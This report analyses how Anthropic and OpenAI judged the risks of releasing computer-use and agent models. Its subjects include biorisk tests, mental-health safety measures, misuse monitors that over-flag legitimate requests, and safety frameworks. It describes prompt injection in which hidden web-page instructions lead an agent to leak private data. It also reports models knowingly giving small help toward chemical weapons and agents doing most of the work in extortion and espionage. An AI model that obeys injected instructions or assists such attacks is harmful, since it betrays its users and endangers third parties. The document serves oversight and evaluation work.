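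OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 system card*, from November 2025, added mental health and emotional reliance to the standard tests before release. The mental health tests cover signs of delusions, psychosis or mania. By May 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* included mental health tests with simulated users who try to draw out unsafe answers. Unlike a fixed list of prompts, a simulated user can react to each reply and keep pressing.

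Later that month, OpenAI described changes meant to help ChatGPT notice a risk that builds up slowly. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that safe responses in long single conversations "improved by 50%" in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others. It does not give the starting rates. A 50% improvement could be a rise from 40% safe to 60%, which would remove a third of the unsafe answers, or from 60% to 90%, which would remove three quarters.

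OpenAI also addressed warning signs that are spread over separate conversations, such as when someone reveals an intention to hurt another person in one chat and asks an innocent-looking question in the next. A specially trained model now writes short "safety summaries" of these signs, which ChatGPT uses only when they are relevant to a serious concern. OpenAI keeps the summaries for a limited time and separate from the memory that personalises ChatGPT's answers. With the summaries, GPT-5.5 Instant's safe responses across several conversations improved by 52% for harm to others and 39% for suicide and self-harm, but OpenAI again did not give the starting rates.

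The summaries ChatGPT keeps for safety can also be wrong. In more than 4,000 evaluations, they scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy. A mistaken summary could make ChatGPT treat an ordinary question as a threat, though OpenAI found no meaningful difference in users' preferences in everyday chats.

These tests measure whether ChatGPT responds safely to people who show signs of danger, but not whether ordinary memory makes people more dependent. To measure that, OpenAI would need to follow people using ChatGPT with and without its memory feature over weeks or months, and include enough heavy users to see what happens to them.

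## Informal and structured judgment compared

OpenAI explained its decision on GPT-4.1 in a few public remarks. Anthropic and OpenAI each published fuller reasons for releasing a model that operates a computer. Anthropic decided in October 2024 that its existing safeguards were enough, based mainly on a short argument. In July 2025, OpenAI applied its safeguards against biological weapons to ChatGPT agent as a precaution, after a much longer and more formal assessment.

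### Anthropic's argument for releasing computer use

On 22 October 2024, Anthropic released an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet that could look at screenshots, move a cursor, click and type. Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model* argues that these abilities mainly made it easier for the model to apply skills it already had, so the company worried more about present-day harms than about future catastrophes. At the time, Anthropic required stronger safeguards for models at AI Safety Level 3 and above. It kept the new model at Level 2.

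Anthropic's *Model Card Addendum* gives a reason for each catastrophic risk in the company's policy:

- Operating a computer was unlikely to add much risk of chemical, biological or nuclear attack unless the model also did well on tests of dangerous knowledge and skills.
- Existing tools could already do most of what the feature offered a hacker. A novice might use it to run attack scripts, but someone who needed that much help probably lacked the knowledge to pose an extreme threat.
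- Anthropic tested software engineering as an early sign of dangerous autonomy, and a model doesn't need to click on a screen to write software.

The main evidence was that the feature worked badly. On OSWorld, a test that uses ordinary desktop and web programs, the model completed 14.9% of tasks, or 22% when allowed more steps. People complete about 72%. Anthropic's testers also looked for everyday misuse and identified mass account creation, mass content distribution, evasion of age checks and abusive form-filling, but judged none imminent. Anthropic built classifiers to detect misuse and took extra precautions for the coming US elections.

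The decision was partly informal by this report's definitions. Anthropic named the harms and ran formal tests of the model's knowledge. Government institutes in Britain and the United States also tested the model before release. But Anthropic published no threshold for computer use and no comparison of attackers with and without it.

The three reasons also differ in how long they could last. The first two depend on the model or its user lacking knowledge, and each new model was likely to know more. The third doesn't depend on how well the model clicks. Anthropic also had reason to think this skill might improve quickly, because it had trained the model on only a few simple programs, such as a calculator and a text editor, and was surprised by how fast the model generalised from them.

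Anthropic also argued that computer use might worsen the risks of later models if they needed Level 3 or 4 safeguards, so it was better to learn about the problems while the stakes were low. That is a good reason for an early release, provided the company learns enough before the stakes rise. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 were more open to harmful misuse in some computer-use settings, and that they knowingly gave small amounts of help towards chemical weapons. Anthropic was therefore right about the danger, and more than a year of practice had not removed it, although the company did find the weakness in its own tests.

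### OpenAI's precaution with ChatGPT agent

ChatGPT agent combined a research tool, a browser the model operated by sight, and a terminal for running code. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) treats it as "High" in biology and chemistry. Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* notes that this was a first for an OpenAI launch.

OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It argued that its previous models were already close to that threshold, and that several increases that each looked minor could together take a model past it.

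The test results were mixed:

| Test | ChatGPT agent | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 350 questions on fixing virology experiments | No better than earlier models | Average human score: 40% |
| 108 questions on errors in published laboratory procedures | Best of the models tested | Median expert: 42%, above every model |
| Unwritten laboratory knowledge | Between 63% and 80% | 80th-percentile expert: 63%; experts' consensus: 80% |
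| Ten questions that need a thorough literature search | 4 correct | o3's average: 1.5 correct |

The last result comes from SecureBio, which chose questions that o3 usually got wrong. If o3 had a 15% chance of answering each question correctly, it would get at least four right about 5% of the time, so the result suggests, but does not prove, a real improvement. Seven outside experts also spent three to five hours each with a version that did not refuse requests. They thought it could greatly help people with laboratory experience, but that its mistakes could still delay a semi-experienced person by months.

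OpenAI's threat model was much more detailed than Anthropic's. Working with outside specialists, OpenAI traced how an attacker might obtain or modify a known respiratory virus. It called a step critical if failing at it would stop or seriously slow an attacker, several kinds of attacker faced it, and AI could help a lot with it. OpenAI concluded that an attacker would have to keep questioning the model for weeks or months, which gives monitors time to detect the attacker. It therefore had automated monitors check all the agent's traffic, and it banned users who sought dangerous help. It also listed developments that could change its assumptions, such as the public release of an unexpectedly capable model.

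The precaution would also have blocked some biologists' legitimate questions. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, the monitor that decides what to block caught 84% of the dangerous content, but about 35% of what it flagged was acceptable.

It is hard to tell how much computer control influenced the decision. When OpenAI released GPT-5 the following month, it gave the model's reasoning version the same precautionary label, so the models' growing knowledge must have mattered a great deal. But SecureBio found that the agent beat o3 mainly on tasks that required finding and combining several sources. OpenAI's framework also mentions ordering materials over the internet as an ability to test, which computer control could help with.

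The agent's ability to act online created more immediate risks, which OpenAI handled outside the framework. One is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page for the model to follow. In tests where such instructions told the model to fetch and leak private data, ChatGPT agent resisted 67% of the time, compared with 75% for an earlier OpenAI agent built on o3. It refused high-stakes financial tasks, such as transfers between accounts, 89% of the time, compared with 98% for the earlier agent. These figures are for the model alone, without OpenAI's other protections, such as pausing when the user stopped watching the agent in a sensitive account. Some of the clearest measured declines were in everyday safety, which the most formal part of the assessment, on biology, did not cover.

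NTI's *Risky Business* praised OpenAI for acting without definitive evidence. Fortune (2025) quoted an OpenAI employee who thought it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the model without comprehensive safeguards. Both views are reasonable given how severe the harm could be.

### The later misuse of Claude Code

The best-known misuse of an AI agent in this period involved Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025), published in August, describes a criminal who used it to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published in November, describes a group that Anthropic believes was sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code against about 30 targets and succeeded in a few cases. The AI did 80 to 90% of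 the work, and people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each attack.

Neither case contradicts the judgment of October 2024. The attackers used later, stronger models. They also used a coding agent, which can work through typed commands and software tools without moving a cursor around a screen. The harm was serious, but well below the catastrophes the judgment covered. Anthropic says the espionage relied on abilities that were absent or much less developed a year earlier. Anthropic has an interest in saying so, because it makes the earlier release look better, but the OSWorld scores from 2024 support the claim.

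The cases do undermine one of the reasons Anthropic gave. In 2024 it expected that attackers who needed a lot of automation would lack the knowledge to be very dangerous. The August report describes a criminal who sold working ransomware but apparently couldn't have built its main components without Claude. Less than a year after the computer-use release, a model could supply some of the knowledge that novices lacked.

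Anthropic wrote that its conclusion held "at this level of capability" and that it would study the threat further as the feature improved. It did not say at what level the conclusion would stop holding.

Misuse has continued, and Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas of harm, including cyberattacks, fraud and biology. Because these cases involve even newer models, they are evidence for decisions made today but can't settle one from 2024.

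### How much judgment the frameworks leave

A published framework can still rely partly on judgment. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets performance levels in advance for its automated tests, and reaching one suggests that a model may have crossed a threshold. But the final decision also reflects "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". This clause allowed OpenAI to treat ChatGPT agent as more dangerous than its tests had shown, and it could also allow OpenAI to decide that a worrying score overstates the danger.

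The Safety Advisory Group then only makes a recommendation. OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive appoints, makes the final decision and can do so without the group. The board can reverse the decision.

Anthropic has relied on staff opinion to conclude that a model had not reached a capability threshold. According to its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the model did so well on most automated tests of AI research that they were no longer informative. Anthropic based its conclusion mainly on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought better tools could make the model a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Those employees probably knew more about the model's weaknesses than any test revealed. But even if one in six of all employees had disagreed, a random sample of 16 would have included none of them about 5% of the time. Employees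 may also hesitate to give an answer that would bring burdensome restrictions on their own company.

The same month, Anthropic moved its whole policy towards judgment backed by argument. The old policy tied each capability level to required safeguards and implied that Anthropic would pause if it could not provide them. The new one relies on Risk Reports, which include Anthropic's reasons for going ahead. Anthropic also recommends that developers across the industry make a "strong argument" that catastrophe will not become much more likely. It admits that developers may disagree widely about what counts as a good assessment.

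GovAI notes that the old arrangement gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had reached a higher level, since doing so would have obliged the company to adopt very expensive safeguards or even to pause. A fixed trigger therefore works only if the company is willing to admit that it has been reached.

Removing the trigger also has drawbacks. GovAI expects less of an outcry if Anthropic reports unacceptable risk and justifies a release anyway than if it breaks a promise to pause. Anthropic also sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, and it needs outside review of its reports only in narrow circumstances. GovAI was unhappy with the change at first but came to view it more positively, partly because no other leading company explained its decisions to proceed in such a structured way.

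### What OpenAI's framework guarantees

Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, examined how strongly the framework binds OpenAI. They sorted its provisions by whether they allow, encourage, request or demand an action, with only a demand leaving OpenAI no way to avoid it. This scale comes from research on how objects influence what people do. They also compared the framework with a list of 24 categories of AI risk compiled by researchers at MIT.

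They found that the framework requests some evaluation in three of the 24 categories and demands it in none. Fraud is among the categories where it only allows evaluation. They also concluded that it encourages OpenAI to release models with "medium" capabilities for severe harm, and that it allows the chief executive to release more dangerous ones.

The finding about the chief executive's power follows from the framework's text. The one about "medium" capabilities is less convincing, since not requiring extra safeguards for a model is different from encouraging its release. The standard for what counts as a demand is also so strict that hardly any voluntary policy could meet it. Coggins and colleagues rely partly on the fact that the framework is only a PDF file, but a law is also only a text until somebody enforces it. California's Senate Bill 53 has since given large developers' frameworks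 some legal force.

They also write that the chief executive co-leads the board committee that oversees these decisions. By the time of the Musk v. Altman trial, board member Zico Kolter chaired the committee. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that follows OpenAI's restructuring, quotes Kolter's testimony that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a release. So this oversight has had some effect, although two requests don't show what would happen if the chief executive refused one.

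### Safety cases and release reviews

OpenAI has since begun to ask for more explicit arguments. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, about the risks of a system, and the aviation and nuclear industries use them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls them an "aspirational north star" and concedes that they will be hard to make as rigorous for AI as they are in those industries. *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes safety cases as part of the company's process. OpenAI now also requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before public release.

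A safety case could improve decisions about extensions because it must link each conclusion to its evidence, so it is easier to see which conclusions a new feature undermines. The reviews may help less because they take place when a model moves to a new stage, and a model given a voice feature after release has already passed them all.

Outsiders may be able to check some of this work. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced on 16 November that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The arrangements cover disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. How much the assessments add will depend on whether the assessors can publish findings that OpenAI dislikes.

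### Strengths and weaknesses of each

Informal judgment is much faster. Anthropic needed three short paragraphs for its reasoning on catastrophic risk, whereas OpenAI drew on more than a year of work on biological and chemical threats. But a company has to do much of that work only once. OpenAI could use the same kind of safeguards for GPT-5 a few weeks later.

An informal discussion can also cover more kinds of harm, because nobody has to fit them into an official category. Anthropic's testers considered fake accounts and age checks, which fall outside OpenAI's three tracked categories. But people in a discussion tend to list only the harms that occur to them. OpenAI's more systematic work on biology led its experts to identify a second danger that its "High" threshold does not cover, which is help for people who already have expertise. OpenAI added protection against that too.

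A formal assessment usually leaves a better record, though length alone doesn't make a record easy to check. Anthropic's three reasons were brief, but each was specific enough that later events could undermine it. OpenAI published far more about ChatGPT agent but withheld parts of its Safeguards Report, partly to avoid helping attackers. *ChatGPT Agent*, a critique from July 2025, objects that OpenAI did not say whether it had put its "High" security controls in place, and that outsiders could hardly have disproved a claim that it had.

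Commercial pressure affects both methods. With informal judgment, a manager who wants to release a product can ask colleagues until one agrees. Written thresholds make that harder, but crossing one can be expensive. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead. A company facing that expense has a reason to interpret its test results leniently. With ChatGPT agent, OpenAI accepted extra costs that its test results did not strictly require, which is better evidence of independence than the wording of any policy. Under either method, the most important safeguard is someone who can stop the release and doesn't gain from it.

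Formal methods are more prone to false precision than informal judgment. OpenAI warns that its confidence intervals can be too narrow on small tests, because they reflect how much a model's answers vary but not how much the score would change with different questions. Readers may still trust "67%" more than "none deemed imminent", although the phrase is harder to refute because it is vaguer.

A page of specific reasons is usually enough for a weak model that is far from every threshold. A formal assessment is worth the effort once a model could do severe harm without its safeguards.

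### Why the known cases cannot show which method predicts better

Neither company's decision led to a known catastrophe, but a catastrophe was unlikely whichever method they used. The decisions also came nine months apart and concerned different models, and OpenAI's safeguards may have prevented harm that would have shown its precaution was necessary.

A fair comparison would take many more cases. Suppose informal judgments turn out wrong 10% of the time and structured ones 5% of the time. By the formula used earlier for spoken prompts, a study with an 80% chance of detecting that difference would need

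*n* = 7.84 × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.95) / 0.05² ≈ 430

decisions of each kind, and somebody would have to establish how every one of them turned out. The public record contains a handful.

More cases alone wouldn't show which method works better, because companies save their most careful assessments for their most dangerous models. Structured judgment could have the worse record for the same reason that intensive care wards have more deaths than ordinary ones. To avoid this, a company could use both methods on the same extensions. Before each formal assessment, a few people who know the system would each spend a few minutes writing down how likely they think a particular kind of misuse is. The company would later compare both their estimates and those from the formal assessment with what happened. Over several years, this would show whether the formal work improves the predictions.

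### A one-page record

An evaluator can leave the same short record after an informal or a structured judgment. The example below shows what that record might have looked like for computer use in October 2024. The first four entries follow Anthropic's published account. The last three are invented, because Anthropic published no minimum increase, no disagreement among its staff and no specific condition for reopening the decision.

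| Entry | Computer use, October 2024 |
|---|---|
| Change | Claude 3.5 Sonnet can operate a computer from screenshots. Developers get it as a public beta. The same release also improves the model's coding. |
| Baseline | Existing tools for automating attacks and online tasks. The next-best model scores 7.7% on OSWorld. |
| Scenarios | A spammer creates accounts in bulk. A child gets past an age check. A web page contains hidden instructions for the model. A novice runs attack scripts. |
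| Tests | OSWorld: 14.9%, or 22% with more steps, against about 72% for people. Testers inside and outside the company looked for misuse. Separate tests covered knowledge of weapons, hacking and software engineering. |
| Smallest increase that matters | Novices complete 10 percentage points more of a set of practice attacks with the feature than with existing tools. |
| Dissent | One tester expects bulk account creation to become practical within six months and wants a limit on sign-ups now. |
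| What would reopen the decision | A score above 40% on OSWorld, a confirmed crime in which the model did most of the work, or a plan to add the feature to a model that needs Level 3 safeguards. |
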